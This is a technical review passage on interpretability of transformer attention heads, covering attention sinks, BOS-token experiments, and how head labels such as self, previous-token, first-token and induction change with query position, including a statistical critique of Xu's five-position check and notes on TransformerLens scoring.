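The first token's position vector contributes most to the attention sink. The first token normally receives by far the most attention, but replacing its position vector drops its share below the 0.034 or so that perfectly even attention would give it. Changing the word at the start makes almost no difference. The query bias explains a good part of the sink but not all of it, since the first token still receives 0.251 without the bias, more than seven times the even share.

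This route can't explain every sink, because Llama models have no query bias, and Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that sinks also form in models without feed-forward networks and in models without position encodings. Training seems to produce sinks using whichever components a model has.

### Moving the BOS token

In models that start every text with a BOS token, the sink could depend on that token or on its position. Kiya and colleagues tested this by swapping the BOS token with the 16th token in 100 64-token Wikipedia passages. The table shows the percentage of heads that gave each position more than 0.3 of their attention on average.

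| Model | First place, before | First place, after | 16th place, before | 16th place, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 93% | 92% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99% | 89% | 0% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 17% | 0% | 64% |

When the BOS token is moved from position 0 in the Llama models, the ordinary word that replaces it draws almost as much attention as the BOS token did there, and the BOS token also remains a sink. In Mistral, the sink mostly follows the BOS token. Many of Mistral's "first-token heads" would be more accurately called "BOS heads", although normal text can't distinguish the two because the BOS token comes first.

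Removing the BOS token gives a similar result. Peng and colleagues found that the share of heads with a sink at position 0 fell from 87% to 2% in Mistral but only from 94% to 89% in Llama-3.1-8B, where only the first two layers lost sinks. They attribute the difference to Mistral's sliding-window attention, which lets each token attend only to recent tokens. The first token would often have been outside the window during training, so the model was less likely to learn a sink based on position.

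The format of the training texts could also matter. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained small, 120-million-parameter models. When the BOS token had always come first in training, removing it cut the share of heads with a sink from 91% to 0.05%. A model trained without a BOS token still had a sink at position 0 in 65% of heads. Mistral also lost its sink without the BOS token, but its prediction error (its loss) fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39, whereas the first small model's rose from 2.69 to 7.56.

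### Why a head would use a sink

The softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, even when no token is useful. The first token's value vector is very short, so concentrating attention on that token (an attention sink) can effectively switch the head off by keeping its output small, much as Vig suspected in 2019.

Barbero and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that models need an attention sink because repeated averaging would otherwise make the tokens' vectors too similar. When they replaced a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" with "best", the change affected other tokens much more if the BOS token was missing. Their theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token more than 0.8 of their attention was 46% at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. These figures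 fit the prediction, although the three models probably differ in more than size.

Better evidence comes from models with gated attention, which gives a head another way to switch off by scaling its own output down to zero. In a comparison of models with about a billion parameters, Peng and colleagues found that adding a gate reduced the share of heads with a sink from 54% to 0.5% and raised the average score on five tests from 52.3% to 54.6%. A method that makes the sink form more easily also raised the average to 54.6%. These results suggest that models benefit from a reliable way to switch heads off, and that a sink is one of several that work.

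Other accounts give the sink a more active role. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes the model storing information at the sink and retrieving it later. *BOS Summary* (2026), which deals with models that process both images and text, cites an argument that the sink holds global information that shapes the output. Both ideas are difficult to apply to position 0 because the causal mask stops the first token from receiving anything from the rest of the text. It therefore can't store a summary of that text, although a sink further along could.

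Li and colleagues treat the sink more as a side effect of the lack of averaging at position 0. When they rescaled each head's output to even out the differences between positions, sinks largely disappeared and training was faster.

### When the patterns should hold

An attention peak at a fixed offset should stay at that offset when the query position changes, unless token content outweighs it. That would take a very large shift in the scores in Gemma's previous-token head, but a repeated word can be enough in GPT-2's early previous-token heads. In both models, exceptions should depend mainly on which tokens are nearby and much less on whether the query is at position 50 or 200.

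A head that uses the first token as a sink should keep attending to it until a real match appears. In 2024, Barbero and colleagues described a third head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends to the BOS token unless the previous token is an apostrophe. The BOS token scores about 2, an apostrophe just before the query scores about 7, and everything else scores around zero or below. Gemma splits "I'm" into "I", an apostrophe and "m", so the query at "m" gives the apostrophe about 150 times as much weight as the BOS token.

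In this head, the row just after an apostrophe would get a previous-token label, while nearly all the other rows would get a first-token label. The first-token label would be right far more often. But Barbero and colleagues later found that the BOS token has the shortest value vector in this head and the apostrophe the longest, so the head's output is largest in the few rows where the first-token label is wrong.

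## How the query position can change the label

The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B gets different labels in different rows because its attention moves. A label can also change while a head behaves the same way, either because two targets are the same token or because the labelling rule becomes stricter or looser as the query position changes.

### Targets that coincide

At query position 0, the current token is also the first token, so every head there is both a self head and a first-token head. There is no previous token. Code that replaces position −1 with 0 makes all three targets the same. Python code that uses −1 directly picks the last token of the text, which the causal mask hides, so every head's previous-token score is zero. At position 1, the previous token is the first token, as in the row for "fell" in the six-token example.

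The local class in Xu's scheme averages the attention on the tokens two to five places back, so it overlaps with the first token at more query positions. At position 5, the token five places back is the first token, at position 0. If a head at position 5 gives the first token 80% of its attention, its local score is at least 20%, even if the tokens in between get none.

Leaving out the early rows solves this, but the number of rows to leave out depends on the classes. Mudarisov and colleagues could leave out only position 0 because they had no previous-token class. Adding one means leaving out position 1 as well. Xu's local class means leaving out positions 0 through 5, which is only six rows in a text of 256 tokens.

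Repeated words cause the same problem anywhere in a text. In "day by day", an induction head at the second "day" attends to "by", the token that followed the first "day", and so does a previous-token head. When a word occurs twice in a row, as in "had had", the token after the first copy is the second copy, so the induction target is the current token. Finding these rows requires checking the words as well as the positions.

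### A threshold that moves along the text

Selectivity compares the attention on a target with a baseline that depends on T, which Xu defines as the number of tokens "in context". At the last token of a 256-token text, T must be 256. At position 50, it could be the 51 tokens the query can attend to or all 256 tokens in the text. Neither *Spectral Probe-Circuits* nor the companion paper, in which Xu follows heads through training, specifies which.

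If T counts only the visible tokens, the 30× bar requires very different shares of attention at different positions:

| Query position | Attention needed, constant baseline | Attention needed, measured baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | impossible | 75% |
| 30 | 100% | 50% |
| 50 | 60% | 37.5% |
| 100 | 30% | 23.1% |
| 255 | 11.8% | 10.5% |

A head that gives its own token 25% of its attention in every row would be unclassified at position 50 but a self head at position 255. With the constant baseline, no head can get a label before position 30. If T is always 256, the last row of the table applies everywhere and this problem does not occur.

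This drift can add or remove a head's label, but it can't turn a self head into a previous-token head. Both classes have a single target and the same T, so the target with more attention has the higher selectivity at every position, and a switch between these two labels must have another cause.

### Near ties

The ratio of two weights in a row depends only on the difference between their scores:

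A(i, i) / A(i, i−1) = exp(s(i, i) − s(i, i−1))

If a head gives 0.45 of its attention to the current token and 0.42 to the previous one, its scores for them before the softmax differ by only 0.07, and a slightly different word could change its label from self to previous-token. The head that Elhage and colleagues found in a one-layer model, which attended to either the current or the previous token, could change label this way. The previous-token head in Gemma 7B would not, since its smallest measured score gap between those two tokens was 10.6.

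How often the label flips depends on the average gap and on how much the gap varies from token to token. If the variation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the share of flipped rows is:

| Average gap in scores | Typical ratio of the two weights | Rows with the other label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 31% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 16% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 2% |

Even a head that typically favours its own token by 1.6 to 1 would look like a previous-token head in almost a third of its rows. These errors are random, so using more rows reduces them. If the rows were independent, a majority vote over five of them would be wrong about 17% of the time, and a vote over 101 rows would be wrong less than 0.01% of the time. Rows from the same text share most of their visible tokens, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

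Voting across rows doesn't help when the average gap between self and previous-token attention is zero. Either label is then equally likely to win, however many rows the vote includes, so the accurate label is "self and previous-token".

We have some reason to expect training to break such ties. In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) studied a simplified model with a single row of attention, in which training can adjust every score and value vector freely. For a two-way classification task, they proved that the largest weight goes to 1 and all the others go to 0, even though a more even spread could solve the task equally well. A token with a slightly more useful value vector gets more weight, so its value vector improves faster and its weight increases further.

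The process is slow because the force behind it grows only with the logarithm of training time. It also stops partway if the model minimises squared error, since the error vanishes too quickly. Real heads have even less freedom, because the same matrices have to work for every row of every text. The proof suggests that training tends to remove near ties, but it doesn't establish how many remain.

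### The token at the query position

An induction head needs an earlier copy of the current token. Where there isn't one, it often rests on the first token.

In a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no feed-forward networks, the two induction heads, L1H5 and L1H6, often attend to the first token when the current token is new. When the current token has occurred before, they attend to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. In "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley", the model splits the surname into "D", "urs" and "ley". A row from the first "urs" would suggest a first-token head, while a row from a later "urs" would suggest an induction head. The suggested label changes because the later "urs" is a repeat, and the difference in position is incidental.

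Varre and colleagues used only some query positions to identify sink heads. They trained small two-layer models on 13-token sequences. Each sequence had a BOS token, a run of random tokens, a cue that pointed back to one of the random tokens, and finally the token that had followed that random token. Only the final token was predictable. They averaged each head's attention to the BOS token over the random tokens' query positions, leaving out the BOS token's own position and the last two, and counted the head as a sink head if the average was above 90%.

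The study kept only models that got at least 95% of the final tokens right, so some heads in each model must have been doing the induction. A head could therefore be a sink head by this measure and still perform its main function at the cue, a query position that the measure leaves out. In a sequence this short, including the cue could have lowered an average of 98% to 89%, just under the threshold, and measuring only at the cue could have hidden the sink entirely.

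When the training loss covered only the final token, the heads mostly duplicated each other and formed almost no sinks. Sinks appeared when the loss also covered the random tokens, for which a model can do no better than make the same uniform prediction every time. They were more common when positive attention weights were rescaled to sum to 1, as in softmax, than when the same functions were used without rescaling. This fits the view that a sink lets a head switch off.

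Xu's test texts have the opposite bias. Each one ends with the second A, so the last row always belongs to a token that has occurred before. Most other rows belong to random filler. If the filler comes from the same range of 9,900 tokens as A and B, a filler token at position 200 has about a 2% chance of being a repeat. Row 255 and row 200 therefore usually differ in both position and kind of token, and either could change the label. Moving the second A to different places in the text would separate the two effects.

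Even at the second A, some heads combine the first-token and induction roles. Xu found three heads in Pythia 1B with induction selectivities between 30× and 50× and describes them as likely doing so.

Where self and previous-token heads attend can also depend on the token at the query position. In the two-layer model with the "Dursley" example, the previous-token head, L0H0, sometimes attends to the current token instead, as at "to". At "Barcelona", it attends heavily to the marker at the start of the text. L0H2 looks like a self head on average, but it often attends to every copy of the current token. If a word has occurred three times before and all four copies get equal weight, the current position gets only 25%.

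In that case, the lower number is a little misleading. L0H2 is in the first layer, where copies of a word have the same value vector in this model, so attending to an earlier copy produces the same output as attending to the current one. Treating L0H2 and two similar heads as if they always attended to the current token made little difference to the induction heads that use their output. A rule that withdraws the self label at repeated words would describe the attention pattern correctly but obscure the fact that the head's function hasn't changed.

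Because of this dependence on the token, the choice of test text also matters. A head's behaviour on a specific dataset can look quite different from its behaviour on a broad range of text, as Anthropic noted when it introduced HeadVis, a tool for visualising heads, in its Transformer Circuits Thread.

### Distance and the positional kernel

Some heads change gradually along the text, whatever the tokens are. The split of attention into position and content factors in the first layer of GPT-2 small helps to explain why. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, rescales the position factors in each row to sum to 1 and calls the result a positional kernel:

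kernel(i, j) = exp(q(i) · P(j) / √d) / [the sum of the same expression over positions 0 to i]

Here P(j) is the position part of the key. The full pattern is the kernel multiplied by a content factor and rescaled to sum to 1:

A(i, j) ≈ kernel(i, j) · content(i, j) / [the sum of kernel · content over positions 0 to i]

Gibson compared this approximation with the true attention of six heads on 100 texts. The approximation typically put about 5% of the attention in the wrong place, which is accurate enough for most labels but not when two labels are nearly tied.

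The kernels come in three types. Local kernels, such as L0H7's, concentrate on the nearest tokens. Slowly decaying kernels, such as L0H9's, cover a much wider stretch of text, and nearly uniform kernels, such as L0H5's, cover all of the text about equally. A kernel's shape depends only weakly on the current token, and the kernel moves with the query.

The type of kernel determines how far away a competing token can be. L0H1, L0H10 and L0H5 all attend to earlier copies of the current token. L0H1 and L0H10 have slowly decaying kernels and favour copies that are fairly close, while L0H5 gives a distant copy almost as much weight as a near one. A word that last occurred 400 tokens ago could therefore take attention away from the current token in L0H5 but would have much less effect in L0H1.

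A broad kernel also spreads attention more thinly as the text gets longer. The table shows this with two invented heads in a text of 256 tokens. The broad head has a uniform kernel and a content factor of 20 for the current token and 1 for every other token. The local head has equal content factors, and its kernel halves with each step back. For each head, the table gives the attention on the current token and its selectivity. The measured baseline is averaged over the other visible tokens in one selectivity column and over all 255 other positions in the other, with hidden positions counted as zero.

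| Head | Query position | Attention to current token | Selectivity, visible tokens | Selectivity, whole text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broad | 10 | 67% | 20× | 510× |
| Broad | 50 | 29% | 20× | 102× |
| Broad | 255 | 7% | 20× | 20× |
| Local | 10 | 50% | 10× | 255× |
| Local | 50 | 50% | 50× | 255× |
| Local | 255 | 50% | 255× | 255× |

Neither head's behaviour changes meaningfully along the text, but most of the rules make at least one head seem to change. With selectivity over visible tokens and a 30× threshold, the broad head never gets a label, and the local head gains the self label at position 30. With selectivity over the whole text, the local head is labelled self everywhere, but the broad head loses that label between positions 50 and 255. With a fixed cut-off of 0.3, the local head also keeps its label throughout, but the broad head loses its label before position 50.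 Under the largest-weight rule, both heads are labelled self throughout, including at position 255, where the broad head gives 93% of its attention to other tokens.

The ambiguity in Xu's T therefore affects both how strict the threshold is and which kind of head will seem to depend on position.

Distance can also change which token gets the most attention. Suppose a kernel halves every 50 tokens, and the first token has a content factor of 8 while every other token has a factor of 1. At position 50, the first token gets four times as much attention as the current one. The two are equal at position 150, and by position 200 the current token gets twice as much. The largest-weight rule would label this a first-token head in the first 150 rows and a self head after that.

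The self label would also be fragile. A kernel that halves every 50 tokens gives the current token only 1.4% more weight than the previous one, so tiny differences in content would determine whether the label is self or previous-token. The same head's label would change systematically from first-token to a nearby token, then switch randomly between the two nearest tokens.

It is unclear how often real heads behave like this, because the split is less exact beyond the first layer and the weight on position 0 may not follow a smooth curve.

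### Averaging over texts and positions

Local heads should have noisier labels than broad ones. The noise comes partly from the softmax denominator, which depends on all the visible tokens. Gibson shows that the denominator's stability depends on the sum of the squared kernel weights and on how strongly the head responds to content. The reciprocal of that sum is the effective number of tokens in the average. This number is 256 for a uniform kernel over 256 tokens, but only 3 for the kernel that halves at each step. A few unusual neighbours can therefore easily change a row of the local head, while their effects mostly cancel out in the broad head.

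Averaging over texts works well against this kind of noise, but less well if the texts differ in type. In GPT-2 small, L0H6 and L0H8 respond strongly to very common words such as "the". Gibson found that these heads had atypical denominators on computer code, which has an unusual mix of words. An average over a thousand news articles would be very precise but could still be wrong for code.

An average over positions may also not match the head's attention at any single position. The broad head in the table puts 67%, 29% and 7% of its attention on the current token at the three positions, an average of 34%. Including more late positions would lower the average, and including more early ones would raise it. For an induction head that defaults to the first token, the average depends on the share of words that are repeats. If the head puts 85% of its attention on the first token at new words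 and 5% at repeated ones, its average is 69% in a text with 20% repeats and 29% in a text with 70% repeats. A longer sample from either text would make its average more precise but would not remove this dependence.

Adding more texts while keeping the position and the kind of token fixed can distinguish noise from a systematic change. The average attention patterns at two positions should converge if they differ only because of noise, but if the head depends on position, the difference will remain and become easier to measure. The 2,000 texts in Xu's test set are plenty to average out noise at the last position. However, the last token in every text is a repeated one with 255 tokens before it, so averaging over these texts cannot show what the head does elsewhere.

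## The five-position check on a 124-million-parameter model

The only published test of whether these labels change with query position seems to be a short one in Xu's *Spectral Probe-Circuits*. Xu labelled 30 heads from the last row of their attention patterns, then again from each of four earlier rows. Nearly four in five of the self and previous-token heads had the same label every time. These results support Xu's conclusion that the self class is real, but it doesn't follow that about 20% of single-position labels are noise, as Xu also concludes.

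### How Xu chose the heads

Karpathy 124M has the same design as GPT-2 small, with 144 heads in 12 layers. It was trained from scratch on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and Xu had 89 checkpoints (saved versions) from 17,600 training steps. The test set was the 2,000 random-token texts described earlier, with the second A at position 255.

Xu didn't label all 144 heads for this check. The 30 heads came from a ranking by participation ratio, which measures how much a head's output varies from text to text. For each head, Xu collects the output at the second A in all 2,000 texts. If the head writes nearly the same thing every time, these vectors all lie along one direction. If its output depends on the text, they spread over many directions. A standard decomposition finds the main directions and the share p of the total squared length along each one, and the participation ratio is:

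PR = exp(−[p(1) · ln p(1) + p(2) · ln p(2) + …])

The result is roughly the number of directions in use. It is 1 if everything lies along one direction and 10 if ten directions have equal shares. With shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, it is about 1.9. (The name usually refers to a slightly different formula, 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, which would give 1.5 here.)

Xu ranks heads by summing PR − 1 over the checkpoints, weighting each checkpoint by the increase in the log of the number of training tokens. A head scores highly if its output stays varied for much of training. Xu takes the top 30 heads because the scores level off around there.

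This ranking may not have produced the published list. Xu also tried ranking heads by spread, the gap between a head's highest and lowest participation ratio. In the comparison of the two methods, 29 of the top 30 heads (97%) get a label when ranked by the sum, and 28 (93%) when ranked by spread. The list in the position check has 28. Xu also reports that L6H9, the extreme previous-token head, ranks fifth by the sum and 14th by spread, yet it isn't among the six top-ranked heads that Xu removed in an experiment on the same model. Both details fit the spread ranking better. Using spread wouldn't invalidate the check, but anyone repeating it with the sum would start from a slightly different set of heads.

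### What happened at the other positions

Xu labelled each head by its highest selectivity, with the usual minimum of 30×, at positions 50, 100, 150, 200 and 255.

| Label at position 255 | Heads | Same label at all five positions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self | 14 | 11 | 79% |
| Previous-token | 9 | 7 | 78% |
| Induction | 5 | Not applicable | – |
| Unclassified | 2 | Not reported | – |

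Xu left out the induction heads, calling them "intrinsically position-specific". But these heads depend on a repeated token, so Xu could have tested them too by placing the token's second occurrence at position 100 or 150.

Xu found that 11 of the 14 heads labelled self kept that label at all five positions, far more than expected by chance. If each row were independently labelled self or previous-token with equal probability, a head would match its last-row label at all four other positions one time in 16, so we would expect about one consistent head out of 14. For most of these heads, the label clearly describes more than the last row.

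Xu also supports the self class by noting that its share of consistent heads, 79%, is close to the 78% for the better-established previous-token class. This argument is weaker because the groups are so small. One more consistent self head would have raised that class's share to 86%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 71%. For previous-token heads, the same changes would have given 89% and 67%.

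A 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a percentage from a small sample, makes the uncertainty explicit. If p is the observed share, n is the number of heads and z is 1.96, the limits are:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

This gives about 52% to 92% for self heads and 45% to 94% for previous-token heads. Pooling the two groups (18 of 23 heads) narrows the range only to 58% to 90%. The interval for the difference between the classes is about −30 to +36 percentage points, so either class could easily be much more stable than the other.

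Even these intervals understate the uncertainty a bit, because they treat the heads as a random sample, whereas Xu picked them from the top of a ranking in a single model. For these heads on these texts, 11 of 14 is simply the count. The intervals give a rough idea of how little we can infer from it about other heads.

### Why 79% consistency doesn't mean 20% error

A head counts as consistent only if its labels at the other four positions all match its label at position 255, so a single odd row can make it fail.

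Suppose each of the four other labels disagrees with the last one with probability e, independently of the rest. Then:

(1 − e)⁴ = 11/14, so e ≈ 0.06

The figure for previous-token heads is also about 6%. Putting the ends of the Wilson intervals into the same formula gives about 2% to 15% for self heads and 2% to 18% for previous-token heads. So if errors are independent, a label from another position would most likely disagree with the last position's label about 6% of the time.

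That still isn't the chance that the label at position 255 is wrong, since the other row's label could be the wrong one. If all five rows are equally reliable, each label has about a 5% chance of being wrong, which works out to roughly one of the 23 heads.

Independence is a big assumption, though. These three invented heads would all count as inconsistent self heads:

| Head | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 255 | Most common label |
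| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | Previous | Self | Self | Self | Self | Self |
| Y | Previous | Previous | Previous | Previous | Self | Previous |
| Z | Previous | Self | Previous | Self | Self | Self |

The last-row label describes X well but Y poorly. Z looks like a near tie, so neither label describes it well.

We can bound the disagreement rate without assuming independence. The 14 self heads give 56 comparisons between position 255 and another position. Each of the three inconsistent heads disagrees in one to four comparisons, so 3 to 12 of the 56 disagree, or 5% to 21%. For previous-token heads, the range is 2 to 8 of 36, or 6% to 22%.

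Xu's figure of about 20% is therefore the upper limit. It would be right if all five inconsistent heads were like Y, with a label at position 255 that appears at no other tested position. If they were all like X, which the published counts also allow, none of the 23 single-position labels would be wrong in the relevant sense.

### Noise or a real change along the text

Xu describes the inconsistent labels as "position-specific noise", mostly confusion between self and previous-token. Five heads were inconsistent, so "mostly" should mean at least three. A stricter threshold at early positions can't make a head switch between those two labels.

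Random variation between texts is unlikely to explain many of the label changes either, because Xu averages over 2,000 texts. In any one text, the difference between a head's attention to the current token and to the previous one lies between −1 and 1, so the standard error of the average difference is at most 1/√2000, or about 2 percentage points. A head that typically gives 50% of its attention to the current token and 30% to the previous one would almost never change label by chance.

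The remaining heads are either almost exactly tied or have attention that depends on the position or the kind of token there.

The second group makes independent errors less plausible. Positions 100, 150 and 200 all hold random filler and differ only in how many tokens come before them, so a head with a clear preference at one would probably have it at the others. The rows that disagree with the rest seem more likely to be position 50, which has the shortest context, or position 255, which holds a planted repeat. If position 50 is usually the one that disagrees, the last row gives good labels. If it's usually position 255, Xu's 20% is about right, but the cause could be the repeated token and have little to do with position.

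The full set of 115 labels, five for each of the 23 heads, would do much to resolve this. The selectivities behind them would help even more, because they would distinguish a near tie from a large reversal. Xu has released code and data for this series of papers, so someone could check this without training a model.

The distinction between self and previous-token heads matters for Xu's other results on the same model, such as the order in which the classes emerge. Xu dates a head's emergence to the training step at which its participation ratio first reaches 15. The average is 840 for induction heads, 1,257 for self heads and 1,556 for previous-token heads. But the slowest previous-token head took 4,600 steps, and the other eight average about 1,176. If that one head were really a self head, the self class would average about 1,480 and the order of the two classes would reverse. The early,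 tight cluster of induction heads (800 to 1,000 steps) doesn't depend on this distinction.

### Heads and texts the check left out

None of the 30 heads was a first-token head, so the check did not test that label, although Xu puts 20.1% of the model's heads (29 of 144) in that class.

The ranking probably explains their absence. If the sink depends as little on the first word as it does in GPT-2 small, a head that attends to it should write much the same vector in every text and get a low participation ratio. However, some first-token heads made the equivalent lists for two Pythia models, so the ranking doesn't always exclude them.

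The check covers 23 heads, or 16% of the model's heads. It's hard to say whether the rest would do better or worse. Selecting for a high participation ratio favours heads that attend sharply to a token that varies between texts, and sharp attention should make labels stable. But Xu measured the participation ratio at position 255, the same row that supplied the original labels, and choosing heads for their behaviour in one row could make that row look unusual compared with the others.

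In the limitations, Xu cites the five-position check as a spot check of how sensitive the results are to the test texts, and adds that nobody has examined this systematically for the models with about a billion active parameters. But the check used the same 2,000 texts at every query position, so it can't show how a self head would behave on ordinary prose.

In Pythia 160M, Xu labelled 43% of heads as first-token on the random texts but 15% on natural text. A head could therefore get the same label at all five positions on random tokens and still not fit that label on English text.

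### Later work

Xu proposes fixing the problem by labelling heads from several positions. Mudarisov and colleagues had already used a vote across positions, though with different classes. In later papers, Xu still labels heads from a single attention row. No replication of the five-position check seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu follows labels through training and finds that many heads in OLMoE gain or lose the self label. The number of self heads rose from 37 at the first revision where any self head passed a 50× threshold to 44 at the final revision. Between those revisions, 22 heads lost the label and 29 gained it. The comparison uses the same row each time, so a change of position can't have caused this turnover. But a head that loses its self label at the planted repeat might still show the self pattern at ordinary tokens.

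Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, looks for groups of heads whose attention becomes more or less focused on the same texts. The query is again the last token in random texts, and one chosen position per text in natural text. Xu forms the groups without the labels, but uses the labels to help decide how many groups to use and which one to test. The clearest group is five heads in the first layer of OLMo 1B, all labelled self. That agreement is evidence that the five heads have something in common at the last token, but it doesn't show whether they are self heads at other positions.

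Two independent papers come closer to the question, though neither repeats the test. In *Commutator-Based Symmetry Analysis Identifies Replaceable Attention Heads in Transformers*, Thornton (2026) tests whether a head's average attention pattern depends only on the distance between two tokens. The method shifts the rows and columns of the attention table together and measures how much the table changes. A score of 0 means no change, and a random table would score 1. This is stricter than requiring the same label in every row. A head that gives 60% of its attention to the previous token and 40% to the first would be labelled previous-token almost everywhere, but the 40% would stay on the first token as the query position changed.

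In GPT-2 small, seven of the 144 heads scored below 0.5 on texts of 64 tokens, including the previous-token head L4H11. Thornton replaced the attention of the six strongest with fixed patterns that were the same at every query position apart from the causal mask. This raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 0.3%, so the query position makes very little practical difference for those heads, at least over short texts. Replacing the attention of the seventh head, L0H4, which was close to the cut-off, raised perplexity by another 2.2%.

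Thornton reports that the classification is stable across texts except for heads near the cut-off, but judging by the counts, it seems less stable than that. With a different set of texts of the same length, only three heads scored below 0.5, so at least four of the original seven left the class. One head, L0H1, passed under every setting.

*Pattern-Based Matrix Analysis Under Permutations* (2026) varies the text instead of the position. For each head in GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models, it labels the shape of the whole attention table on 20 prompts and measures how often the head gets its most common label. The average was 96% to 99% for heads with an attention-sink shape and 64% to 74% for the others. This suggests that the first-token heads missing from Xu's check might have been the most consistent group.

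These percentages can't be compared directly with Xu's 79%, because they count individual labels and Xu counts heads whose labels all agree. If a head has a 70% chance of getting its usual label on each prompt, independently of the others, it would get that label on all five prompts only 17% of the time. Xu's labels look much steadier than that, but Xu averages over 2,000 texts, which removes variation that a single prompt leaves in, and uses shape classes that differ from self and previous-token.

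Sink labels can also be wrong if they assume that the sink is the first token. For Qwen2.5-7B, the sink was a different token on about a quarter of the passages. On those passages, labelling the table in its original order missed nearly all the sink patterns. Reordering the tokens changed 23% of that model's labels overall. A head could therefore attend to the same sink token from all five of Xu's positions and still not count as a first-token head at any of them.

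## Classifying a head over many query positions

Labelling a head from many query positions requires a rule for combining the rows of its attention pattern. One option is to average the weights across rows and pick a label from the averages. Another is to label each row and count the labels. The two methods usually agree for a head with one strong target, but they can differ a lot for heads that change label between rows.

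### Averages along a diagonal or a column

Each of the three labels corresponds to a line in the attention table: the main diagonal for self, the diagonal just below it for previous-token, and the first column for first-token. With T tokens, numbered from 0 to T − 1, the averages are:

self = [A(0, 0) + A(1, 1) + … + A(T−1, T−1)] / T

previous = [A(1, 0) + A(2, 1) + … + A(T−1, T−2)] / (T − 1)

first = [A(0, 0) + A(1, 0) + … + A(T−1, 0)] / T

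*Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) calls a head's average attention weight on the previous token its "confidence". The median confidence was 93.5% for the three previous-token heads in the paper's standard softmax model, so those labels are hard to dispute.

Many heads score much lower. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, computed the self average for every head in GPT-2 small. They used 128 sequences, each made of 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. L0H3 scored 0.966, but L4H7, which they describe as an identity (self) head, scored only 0.358. They treat the top ten heads as identity heads. A cutoff by rank can include heads that give little attention to the target, such as the tenth head, L3H0, which scored 0.163.

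Two heads, L3H2 and L3H6, are in the top ten for both self and previous-token. L3H2 scored 0.197 for self and 0.408 for previous-token, so previous-token is the better single label, but that label leaves out much of the head's behaviour.

L0H5 shows how an average score can combine two different behaviours. It scored 0.639 for self and 0.703 for attention to an earlier copy of the current token. These add up to more than 1, so they can't be averages over the same rows. Earlier copies exist only in the second half of each sequence (apart from rare chance repeats), so the 0.703 must be an average over those 100 rows. That leaves at most 0.297 for the current token there. For the self average to reach 0.639 over all 200 rows, the head must give its own token at least 98% of its attention in the first half. L0H5 is therefore an almost perfect self head at new tokens, but at repeated tokens it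 attends mostly to the earlier copy.

### Matching a template

A more general method compares the whole attention table with a template, D, which has a 1 wherever the head should attend and a 0 everywhere else. TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying the insides of language models, includes a detector that does this. Its documentation page, *transformer_lens.head_detector module*, gives this as the default score:

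score = [sum of A(i, j) · D(i, j)] / [sum of A(i, j)]

Each of the T rows sums to 1, so the denominator is T. For the previous-token head in the six-token example, the weights just below the diagonal add up to 4.15, and the score is 4.15/6, or 0.69. A perfect previous-token head would score only 5/6, because the first token has no previous token. This limit hardly matters in a text of 256 tokens, where the maximum score is 0.996.

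The detector can leave out attention to the BOS token, attention to the current token, or both. It sets those weights to zero before computing the score, which removes them from the denominator too:

| Attention left out | Score of the example head |
| --- | --- |
| None | 4.15/6.00 = 0.69 |
| Current token | 4.15/4.60 = 0.90 |
| BOS token | 3.27/3.91 = 0.84 |
| Both | 3.27/3.51 = 0.93 |

The BOS option removes key position 0, whatever token is there. This usefully drops the ambiguous row for "fell", but it can also make a first-token head look like a previous-token head. In a long text, a head that gives 90% of its attention to the first token, 8% to the previous one and 2% to others scores about 0.08 without the option and about 0.80 with it. The higher score describes only how the head distributes its attention outside the sink. That can be worth knowing in a model with strong sinks, but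 it isn't a good basis for the head's main label.

TransformerLens also offers a score based on absolute differences and recommends it for precise work:

score = 1 − [sum of |A(i, j) − D(i, j)|] / T

With the previous-token template and no exclusions, the alternative score always equals twice the default score, minus 1, plus 1/T, which gives 0.55 for the example head. Both scores therefore rank heads identically on texts of the same length. The alternative is more useful with fractional templates, such as 0.8 on the previous token and 0.2 on the first, because the default score doesn't measure how a head divides its attention among the targets.

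The built-in templates cover previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads. For self heads, a user has to supply a table with 1s on the main diagonal, and for first-token heads, one with 1s down the first column. The first-token template is unreliable on short texts. The example previous-token head scores 0.35 on this template, although it gives "Rain" only about 5% of its attention in the rows from "on" downward. Most of the score comes from the top two rows, which look much the same for a first-token head.

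The source code in *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026) has two quirks that can change results without warning. If a user passes a list of texts and the name of a built-in template, the function scores each text with the default settings and ignores any requested exclusions. Scoring the texts one at a time avoids this. The default score also zeroes excluded weights in place, but passing a copy keeps saved attention patterns intact for reuse.

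### The sink metric and the length of the text

The usual measure of attention sinks averages the first column and then applies a threshold. Gu and colleagues count a head as having a sink if:

[A(0, 0) + A(1, 0) + … + A(T−1, 0)] / T > ε

The metric for a whole model is the share of its heads that pass. Gu and colleagues use ε = 0.3 and texts of 64 tokens. Because attention is averaged over rows before the threshold is applied, a head that gives the first token 0.65 of its attention in half of its rows and nothing in the others passes with an average of about 0.33, while a head that gives it 0.28 in nearly every row fails.

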